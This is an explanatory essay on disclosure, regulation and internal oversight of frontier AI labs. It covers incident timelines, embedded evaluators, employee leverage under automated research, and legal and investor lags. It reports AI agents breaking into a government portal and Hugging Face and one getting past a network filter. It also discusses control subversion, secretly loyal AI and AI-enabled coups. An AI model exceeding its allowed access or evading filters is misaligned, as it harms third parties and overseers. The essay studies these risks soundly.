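| Incident in 2026 | Event | Company's discovery | Those affected knew | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | By 12 August | Email sent 10 September, seen 11 September | 24 September, by the Australian government |
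| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | By 16 July, without OpenAI's help | 16 July by Hugging Face; OpenAI named its own agents on 21 July |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations | From April | By 30 July | Unclear | 30 July |
| OpenAI agent in training gets past a network filter | 20 September | By 25 September | Unclear | By 25 September |

The Medicare portal dates come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The Hugging Face dates come mainly from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), and the Anthropic dates from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

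In the Medicare case, 98 days passed between the breach and public disclosure. For up to 55 of those days, OpenAI, including its decision-makers, apparently did not know what its agent had done. A stricter reporting deadline would not have shortened that part of the delay, because nobody at the company had anything to report.

OpenAI took at least another 29 days after its discovery to email Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. It wrote to a public mailbox that officials checked only once a day, and the agency took five days to tell Australia's cybersecurity centre. According to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, Altman admitted that the company's protocols "were not up to scratch here".

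On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for reporting such misbehaviour and six reports, none of which covered the Medicare breach. Tom's Hardware explains that OpenAI puts cases affecting third parties on a "Slow Track" for security reasons. Security can justify a delay in telling the public about a flaw in someone's website, but not in telling the website's owner, who has to fix it.

Hugging Face announced the attack on it four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible, so secrecy can fail when a system interacts with the outside world. For Anthropic's breaches, the public dates do not show how much of the delay from April to July came from late discovery and how much from late disclosure.

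These gaps are not a good proxy for the disclosure gap on capabilities. A break-in can leave traces on someone else's computers, whereas a model that becomes very good at AI research may leave none outside the company. That suggests companies could hide capabilities for longer than incidents. On the other hand, they like to advertise new capabilities but not break-ins.

It is also unclear how many incidents remain unknown. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents" (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*), and he says in the lawsuit that OpenAI's lack of transparency hides the true extent. OpenAI replies that it has published detailed technical and independent reports, and that every major laboratory faces the same problem.

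### What companies have to report

Some newer laws address internal use directly. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to explain publicly how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use. They must also send summaries of their assessments of those risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months. Developers must publish a detailed report only when they deploy a model, which the law defines as making it available to a third party.

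Under the law, a few state officials could therefore learn that a company has a dangerous model before anyone can buy it. The public would not see the summaries, because the law exempts them from public records requests. The company writes the assessment itself, so if it misjudges its model, it will pass the mistake on to the state.

SB 53 also gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. The definition mostly covers death, injury and catastrophic harm, as well as cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring and so makes catastrophe more likely. The intrusion into the Medicare portal would probably not qualify. The reporting period also begins only when the developer discovers the incident, so the deadline does not limit how long an incident can go unnoticed.

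New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, resembles the California law but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. As in California, an official learns of the incident first, and the public may learn little about it.

In the EU, companies can show they comply with the AI Act by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Signatories send the EU's AI Office a report on a model's risks around the time they put it on the market. They must also report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models within five days of learning of them. The AI Act itself requires companies to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross a threshold of computing power. This notice could reveal a large training run months before a release, but not what the model can do or who is using it inside the company.

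All these duties let more officials know about the model, but none of those officials can test it independently, so they depend on what the company tells them.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company and can examine its models and records and talk to its staff, could reduce that dependence. In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving such people "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, 2026). They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

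Outside testing had previously come late in a model's development. In 2025 OpenAI gave several groups early versions of its o3 model as well as the versions it was about to launch, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025). Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a nearly finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Such tests also don't check the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every internal use.

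Anthropic began its programme on 15 October. In Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company says it wants to narrow the gap between what it understands about its systems and what evaluators understand. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four groups: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms differ a good deal:

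| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | Open with approved staff; evaluators must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone else |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material and, in most cases, model architecture | Internal Slack messages, among other things |
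| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute publicly | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* describe the terms of evaluators' access at Anthropic. The company withholds its model architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it will generally share it when a question requires it. Evaluators other than METR have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing the biological and chemical weapons chapter of a risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

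Apollo Research has a weaker position at OpenAI. According to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), its team will examine whether models try to subvert their controls during training, testing and internal deployment. But if an employee tells the team something important, Apollo can't publish it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can prove it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

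Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read internal Slack. An outsider would be most likely to learn of a worry that nobody has put in a report by reading employees' messages. OpenAI says no standards exist yet for such work, evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and it expects to deepen the arrangement.

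Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), is glad that OpenAI voluntarily chose credible groups but thinks the company has fallen short of Altman's pledge. His assessment seems fair. METR will set its own priorities in examining OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which gives it real access to an important decision. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by contrast, describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests. Goodfire will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so its work is closer to consulting than to oversight.

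It's also uncertain how freely staff will talk. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were really dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report in Formosa Deportiva, *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If he is right, some employees may keep quiet even when the rules allow them to talk.

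Gyges doubts that the arrangement can work at Anthropic either. He points out that METR has social ties to people at AI companies, and that any authority it has lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. Anthropic's work with Accenture raises a more ordinary conflict of interest, because the two companies already run a joint business group. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, reports that a group of evaluators has called for embedded evaluators to have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

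METR can't stop Anthropic from doing anything, as Gyges points out, but evaluators who can publish may still give influence to people who can, such as lawmakers or the company's own trustees. Ejecting METR would also be an embarrassing public signal. Much depends on whether evaluators publish before a decision is made and on what they are allowed to include. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from METR's November findings on the pace of research, which is not encouraging, even if the company had sound reasons.

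### The security case for secrecy

Companies have reasons for secrecy besides avoiding criticism. Anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can run it without the developer's safeguards, and each additional person with access makes a leak more likely. In 2025 Anthropic had a policy of sweeping its offices for hidden listening devices, as NBC DFW reported in *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*. Details of how a model broke into a computer could help criminals do the same. News of a breakthrough might make competitors, including Chinese ones, work faster and take fewer precautions.

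Kokotajlo used to find the argument about racing persuasive, but in his AI Futures Project essay he says he now thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can whether or not a company announces its progress. He also expects the Chinese government to learn what is happening through spying and hacking, just as the Soviet Union learned of the Manhattan Project while Congress was told little about it. If he is right, secrecy would mainly shut out Americans who might object.

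Kokotajlo's reply is weaker for model weights and training methods than for other information, because a foreign government that knows a powerful model exists still benefits from stealing its weights or learning how to train it. But a company can guard those while publishing what the model can do and why it considers the model safe, which is roughly what he proposes. He would also let employees criticise the safety argument in public without prior approval. He would give monitored access to ten thousand or more outside researchers, who would send requests to the company's computers and never hold the weights.

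He admits that some dangerous people would learn things sooner under this plan. Ten thousand users are hard to vet, and monitoring might miss a few who were looking for ways to misuse the model. A company could reduce that risk by starting with a few hundred researchers and withholding the most dangerous functions. Security would be a weaker reason for hiding the model's existence from the public, especially if foreign intelligence services already knew about it.

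## How automated research weakens the say of employees

Even a company that hides a new model from the public has to tell the people who build it. These employees are the largest group outside the leadership that hears about key decisions before they are final. Whether only a few people end up controlling those decisions therefore depends a good deal on whether employees can still make the leaders change course.

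### Why staff have leverage now

AI companies find their best researchers very hard to replace. A venture capitalist argues this in Brookings' *Researchers United?*, written in early 2025, and cites one technologist's guess that perhaps 100 people in the world know how to make a state-of-the-art model. That number has grown, but standout researchers can still earn $5 million or more a year, and a company that loses several of them can't train replacements in a few months.

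Employees also know what the company is building, sometimes better than its executives do. They can leave, refuse a particular task or tell outsiders what they know. OpenAI's staff got Altman reinstated in 2023 by threatening to leave.

Brookings concedes that perhaps no employee can stop a release alone. Leaders control the budgets, and when someone resigns in protest, the company can hire someone else with similar ideas. Resigning or refusing therefore works best when many employees do it together, and it works only while the company needs them.

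A single employee can still hurt a company by disclosing what she knows, even if the company would run perfectly well without her. Automation weakens this power mainly by reducing the number of people who know anything worth disclosing.

### Why leaders may stop needing consent

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the main argument in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Like Stead and Hobbs, they start from the fact that even dictators rely on other people, who can refuse to cooperate. In the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson gives the example of a military regime in Ghana that eventually handed back power because too much of society would not cooperate. A regime with good enough AI could have replaced the people who refused.

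Once AI systems can do the work of an AI company's senior engineers, someone has to decide whose instructions the systems follow. In one of Forethought's scenarios, some engineers want the system to respect ethical limits as well as the law, but management argues successfully that this would harm productivity. The company then replaces senior engineers with a system that carries out any legal order, including orders that some of those engineers would have refused.

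The main reason to let staff use the best models is that researchers need them for their work. Automating the research removes that reason, so senior leaders could keep the access to themselves. They could also build AI systems that are secretly loyal to them.

Employees can lose their influence as an unintended side effect when a chief executive automates research because her competitors are doing so. This would require AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, and full automation is unlikely to arrive suddenly.

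Dean Ball, who heads OpenAI's strategic futures team but was writing for himself, makes a similar argument about states. He adds that a government may no longer need willing taxpayers if its revenue comes from data centres.

The argument that automated research weakens employees' say is least convincing for the period before full automation. AI might do most of the research for years while the company still cannot function without its staff, and leaders would then need employees' consent as much as ever.

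### What a walkout would cost

Suppose 90% of a company's researchers walk out, roughly the share of OpenAI's staff who threatened to leave in 2023. Let *a* be the share of research output that AI produces without staff. If people and AI are substitutes, meaning each can do research without the other, staff produce the remaining 1 − *a*, and the walkout reduces the company's research output by a fraction 0.9(1 − *a*).

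In the last column of the table, 100 is the amount staff produced before the company had AI, and they are assumed to still produce that much.

| Share AI produces without staff (*a*) | Output lost in the walkout | Output left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81% | 21 |
| 0.5 | 45% | 110 |
| 0.9 | 9% | 910 |

At *a* = 0.5, the company loses almost half its output but still does more research than its whole staff did before AI. Its leaders might give in anyway, because a rival whose staff stayed would now be working almost twice as fast. At *a* = 0.9, the walkout causes only minor disruption.

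The answer is very different if every project still needs a person at some step. Suppose an experiment takes 100 hours, of which AI does 99, and a researcher spends the last hour deciding whether the result is real. AI finishes nothing without her, so *a* is zero even though AI does 99% of the work. If 90% of the researchers leave and the rest were already fully busy, the company loses about 90% of its output. It could lose somewhat less if the remaining researchers worked longer hours or checked only the most promising results. If each of them completed twice as many experiments, the loss would be 80%.

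Employees' leverage also depends on which steps humans still do. A company can skip a safety review or a second look at some code if it accepts lower quality and more risk, and an impatient chief executive might do that during a walkout. But the company can't skip choosing which experiments to run, so if AI is bad at that, it still needs the employees who do it. Employees whose job is to approve things may therefore have less leverage than they seem to.

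### Whether companies still need their staff

The best evidence would be how much work gets done when people are absent. Companies could study holiday weeks or teams that lost half their members, or run entire projects without human help and have outsiders grade the results. If output holds up, AI is replacing people, but if half-finished work piles up until someone returns, people are still a bottleneck.

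No company appears to have published such a test. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, finds that information on automated AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, provides one of the more detailed measures of how much AI research is automated. Its R&D Automation Index grades work from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", Anthropic's model Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February and 26% in August. It at least collaborated with people in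 more than 90% of the work, but it did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks in its internal July records, which it sorted into 542 categories at different levels of detail, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then investigated how much AI contributed to each task, and a separate Claude model assigned the grades. Anthropic acknowledges that no standard method exists and that having AI judge AI-generated work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

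On the strictest reading, *a* is zero, because only fully autonomous work would certainly continue after a walkout, and Anthropic found none. People still write the prompts for the tasks that Claude leads and supervise them, so this work may stop if they leave. Putting 0.26 into the walkout formula would give a loss of 67%, but that figure holds only if the tasks Claude leads would continue without these people.

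That is probably too strict, because the remaining staff could each supervise more tasks, though less carefully. The index also doesn't measure how much each task contributes to a better model, so Claude could lead 26% of the work and account for 5% of the progress, or 50%.

OpenAI's evidence has a similar weakness. On 6 September, the company announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". *Research acceleration* (2026), by OpenAI, defines this as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) that more than half of the agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed human intervention. That figure excludes failed tasks, so it may understate how much the company relies on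 people.

### What the faster pace means for staff

Other figures measure how fast research or models are improving. In an August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly but that it did not yet believe the pace had doubled, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that benchmark scores have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's earlier documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model gave 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes unreleased models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. METR warns that the figure may exaggerate the real improvement because its benchmarks consist of tasks that are easy to check. Growth before October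 2025 may also have been unusually slow.

Under Anthropic's safety policy, a company meets the threshold for dramatic acceleration if progress is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on its report, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

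Even a true doubling would not mean that *a* is 0.5. METR very tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, but Anthropic told METR that AI mainly assists researchers rather than contributing on its own. If the researchers left, the speedup from assisting them would go too. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

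Individual employees report much larger gains than the company as a whole. In informal polls described in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff using Anthropic's best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considers these polls very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions. But Anthropic's engineers also ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*, yet progress has not sped up eightfold.

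Exaggeration is one explanation. Another is Amdahl's law, which says that the parts of a process that aren't sped up limit how much faster the whole can get. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and left the other 45% unchanged, the whole would take about half as long. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become such a limit at Anthropic.

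All this suggests that Anthropic still needs its people and that a mass walkout would stop most of its research. That may change, since METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR saw non-public data on headcount and on which employees were responsible for which advances. Such data would help a good deal in estimating how much a walkout would disrupt research.

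### What Jacob Coxon's resignation changed

Employees who still have leverage may not use it. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic. He had worked for three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, at OpenAI and then Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, and accused both of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested.

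Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10% and wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

Four days after Coxon's announcement, Amodei published an essay calling for regulation and an industry-wide slowdown. Altman also urged a slower pace, though he and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that companies could manage this themselves. Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that President Trump dismissed fears about the technology as "a hoax" and rejected new rules.

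The timing is only weak evidence that Coxon caused all of this. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published his own warning two days before Coxon left, and both companies had already paused some training in August. Coxon drew much attention to the risks and may have made it easier for executives to speak, but Amodei might well have written the essay anyway.

Anthropic kept building models. According to The Indian Express, METR's report covers three unreleased models, one of which finished training in September or October. The company lost only one person's work when Coxon left. Unlike the OpenAI staff letter of 2023, his warning included no threat that could force the company to act.

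Hubinger, a senior employee, could apparently criticise his company's readiness in public without leaving, which is somewhat encouraging. But Sharma and Monalisa argue in The Indian Express that the public should not have to depend on employees speaking out to learn that something may be going seriously wrong. Coxon could afford to resign and chose to, but an employee with a mortgage or a visa tied to the job might not be able to.

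### What the law does for employees who speak out

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it and told them they could lose equity they had already earned if they didn't. Kokotajlo, one of those employees, refused to sign. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists reported it.

California's SB 53 now protects some employees of frontier developers from punishment for reporting a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and pass the reports to their officers and directors at least once a quarter.

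The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This excludes contractors and might exclude a pretraining researcher like Coxon. Covered employees are protected only if they report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, so the law does not protect a post on social media or a conversation with a journalist.

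It also does not list outside evaluators as protected recipients of disclosures, so an employee who talks to embedded evaluators may have to rely on the company's goodwill. This matters in disputes like the one over OpenAI's dismissals in October.

Some worries do not fit the law's categories. An engineer might learn, for example, that three executives alone have decided whom the next model obeys. Their decision may be lawful, and she may have no evidence of a specific danger, so reporting it might not be protected. Even if it were protected, directors who receive reports once a quarter might not learn of the decision until after the company had trained the model.

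Other laws help a little. The EU's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of its AI Act since August 2026, but most frontier researchers work in the United States. A federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025 would cover more people, including contractors and former employees.

Laws can't help employees raise concerns about things they haven't seen. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. A monitoring system flagged roughly 100,000 records of their activity each week for further automated review, but only about 50 a week reached a person, according to Mint. Employees also see the work of the agents they direct. If agents come to direct one another, fewer people will see enough to notice anything wrong.

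### Whether the last few experts would gain leverage

Some employees might become more powerful as others lose their jobs. In a company of 1,000 equally important researchers, one resignation stops 0.1% of the work. If AI reduces the staff to 20 and every project still needs one of them, one resignation stops 5%, and three people who agree could seriously delay a training run. Twenty people would also find it much easier to organise than 1,000 would.

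Anthropic describes a somewhat similar future in one of its scenarios, where people keep control of the direction while companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or more, according to The Decoder. Anthropic imagines its staff spending most of their time on the single-digit percentage of the work that sets direction, in a passage quoted by the link blog skybrian.

This is a good reply to the claim that leaders will soon need nobody, but a weaker one to the claim that few people will decide. Even if all 20 remaining experts could block a decision, they would still number fewer than 25, and the hundreds of colleagues who left would have no say. The company would also have chosen who stayed. It could keep people who rarely object, pay them enormous sums and watch them closely. Their leverage might not last either, because the company would have a strong incentive to train its next model to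 do their remaining work.

### Whether AI systems could refuse instead

If AI systems replace the employees who could have refused improper orders, perhaps the systems could refuse them instead. Forethought proposes that AI systems follow the law, and that those that do AI research refuse to help anyone bypass security or tamper with a model's loyalties. Several independent groups would test whether the systems behave this way, and security measures would have to hold even against senior executives. Governments could require all of this in their contracts.

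An AI system that refuses improper orders might be a better safeguard than an employee who is afraid of being fired. It doesn't need a salary, and all its copies would refuse, so the company couldn't get around the refusal by looking for a copy that complies. But the company can train another model to comply. The safeguard also fails if executives can use one of the "helpful-only" models that some researchers already have, which aren't trained to refuse.

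It is also hard to specify what the system should refuse. Laws conflict, and the system may lack the information to determine whether an order is legal. Refusal also poses a safety risk, since a model that resists its developers when it assesses them to be wrong may also resist their corrections when its assessment is mistaken.

Even an AI system that refused every unlawful order would replace only part of the check that employees place on a company's leaders. It would refuse to help with a coup or to falsify a report to regulators. But few laws limit how fast a company may train its next model or set how many people must agree first. A system that refuses only unlawful orders would therefore carry out a lawful decision that an engineer could have threatened to resign over because she thought it reckless.

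## Why lawmakers, courts, investors and customers may act too late

Employees can object to a decision on the day they hear about it, but people outside the company usually hear later and take longer to act. To change a key decision, an outsider must know about it, have time to act before it takes effect, and control something the company still depends on, such as money, computers or legal permission to operate.

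Few outsiders have all three. A legislature can ban almost anything, but doing so takes months or years. A cloud provider could shut off the computers a developer rents from it in an afternoon, but it may not know of a reason to, and it would lose the rental income.

### How far AI moves while outsiders decide

Outsiders' total delay is the time they take to learn of something, decide what to do and enforce the decision. Suppose lawmakers hear of a dangerous capability after three months and take six months to pass a law, and a regulator then needs three months to make the company obey. The total delay is 12 months. If AI's ability doubles every *T* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*D*/*T*) during a delay of *D* months.

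The usual measure of ability is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. METR's earlier data gave a doubling time of 129 days (95% confidence interval: 104 to 158 days), according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. For cyber tasks alone, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) estimated that the length models complete 80% of the time doubles every 4.7 months.

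Four months is therefore a reasonable round figure. Two months is a guess at what automated AI research might bring, and nobody has measured it.

| Total delay | Growth in task length, 4-month doubling | Growth in task length, 2-month doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 3 months | 1.7-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 6 months | 2.8-fold | 8-fold |
| 12 months | 8-fold | 64-fold |

If lawmakers set out to regulate a system that can do a week's work and take a year to act, the systems they end up regulating will do two months' work if task length doubles every four months, or more than a year's work if it doubles every two. METR's confidence interval alone gives a 5-fold to 11-fold increase over that year. Acting sooner helps more when progress is faster. Cutting the delay from 12 months to six reduces the growth by a factor of about three with a four-month doubling time, but by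 a factor of eight with a two-month doubling time.

### Why task length is a poor measure of power

A model's power depends not only on how long a task it can complete but also on how many copies a company can run, what those copies have access to and how well everyone else can defend themselves. A model that completes tasks eight times as long therefore isn't eight times as powerful. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out that METR's chart of task lengths covers only programming and AI research and does not measure how many jobs AI could displace or how likely an AI takeover is.

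Task length is an uneven measure even of skill. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested the effect of errors in the human completion times behind the chart. The doubling time moved by less than 10%, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the speed of progress is better known than the level AI has reached.

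Long tasks are the hardest to measure. As of January, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, reports new tests that include more work requiring judgment, which the models did badly on. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

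Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that an AI that succeeds half the time isn't reliable. Naam makes the same objection using figures from real work, estimating that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Eight-fold growth from 16 minutes would give about two hours, which would hardly alarm a legislator, and Naam doubts growth is that fast. But OpenAI's agents improved quickly on longer tasks. Their estimated success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*.

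The calculation is still useful for comparing one delay with another, but it is little help in judging what an AI system could do to anyone at the end of the delay.

### Legislatures and regulators

New York's RAISE Act shows how long an ordinary law takes. The state legislature passed a first version in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final text on 27 March 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. After the signing but before the law takes effect, Anthropic finished training three models that it had not released by early November. The Indian Express reports that the runs ended in July, August to September, and September to October.

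Legislatures can move much faster in an emergency. In March 2020 the US Congress passed a relief law worth about $2 trillion two weeks after the president declared a national emergency over Covid-19. But everyone could see that emergency, and most members of Congress agreed that people needed money. Lawmakers can't see a new capability inside a company, and the experts who understand it best may work for the company and say there is nothing to worry about.

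Congress could get information faster than it can pass a law. Zvi supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks it should ask for the full version of METR's report on the pace of research at the company. Anthropic could contest a subpoena in court, but the report already exists, so nobody would have to start a new investigation.

Regulators have a head start, because their laws are already on the books:

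| Authority | What it can impose | When |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission, through its AI Office | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; orders to restrict or withdraw a model | Since August 2026 |
| California | Fines of up to $1 million per violation | Since January 2026 |
| New York | Fines of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | From January 2027 |
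| Illinois | Independent audits of safety compliance | Law from January 2027, audits from 2028 |

The EU has the strongest powers. It can demand documents, test a general-purpose model itself and order the developer to take it off the European market. But a US company could accept a ban on selling a model in Europe and keep using it at home for research, which is probably how it would use the model in the final months before transformative AI.

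The American fines are tiny for companies of this size. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* gives the New York amounts. Axios reported in September, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, 2026). If that is right, $3 million is about 23 minutes of revenue. A fine of three per cent would be $2.1 billion, which the company would notice but might still pay if it expected the model to be worth far more.

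New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident starts only when the company determines that one has happened or learns facts that make it reasonable to think so. Many of the incidents it covers have already hurt someone. For example, the theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). A company that handed most of its research over to a new model would have no incident to report, but it would have to cover the risks in its next quarterly summary on internal use, which could reach the state almost three months after the decision.

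New York is preparing to enforce the law. Its attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. A new research centre at Binghamton University will also test advanced systems independently. If companies let the centre test models before release, the state would no longer have to rely on the companies' own claims about what those models can do.

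### Courts

Courts can act faster than legislatures. A US judge can issue a temporary restraining order within days if a plaintiff shows that serious harm is imminent. But the plaintiff must also have the right to sue and show that the AI company has probably broken a law, and the company holds most of the evidence.

Elon Musk's case against OpenAI shows that a company can complete a disputed change before trial if the judge doesn't block it early. In November 2024, Musk asked a federal court to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit business. The judge refused in March 2025 and later set a trial for spring 2026, but OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025. A court can sometimes reverse a restructuring, but reversing a training run would be much harder because the company would already have used the model, perhaps to build the next one.

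California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack moved faster, but the state still filed it at least 11 weeks after the attack. The attack took place in July, and the complaint cites something OpenAI reported in early October. The suit may achieve more than a fine would, since it asks for court-ordered changes and gives the state a way to demand internal documents. OpenAI could also settle early. But the court will mostly learn about last summer's agents rather than newer ones.

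### Investors

The leading companies keep seeking more money, and investors can refuse to provide it. In late September, OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Reuters in *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation* (2026). A company raising that much has to satisfy many wealthy investors. But their refusal would slow the company only if it ran short of money before finishing the system that worried them.

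Investors lose much of their influence once they have paid. Newsroom America, relaying MIT Technology Review, calls Anthropic's recent stock-market listing a blockbuster. Anthropic keeps the money it raised even if shareholders later sell on the exchange. A falling share price would still hurt Anthropic, because it would get less for any new shares and its employees' stock would be worth less. But whoever buys the shares probably worries less about the risks than the seller did.

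The listing could also help investors learn more about Anthropic, even though they can't outvote its founders. A listed company has to publish regular accounts and warn shareholders about serious risks, and it can face lawsuits if it misleads them.

Many investors would not want their company to pause, because they would lose money if its rivals carried on. They might prefer a slowdown that applies to every developer, but shareholders cannot arrange that through a single company.

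### Customers

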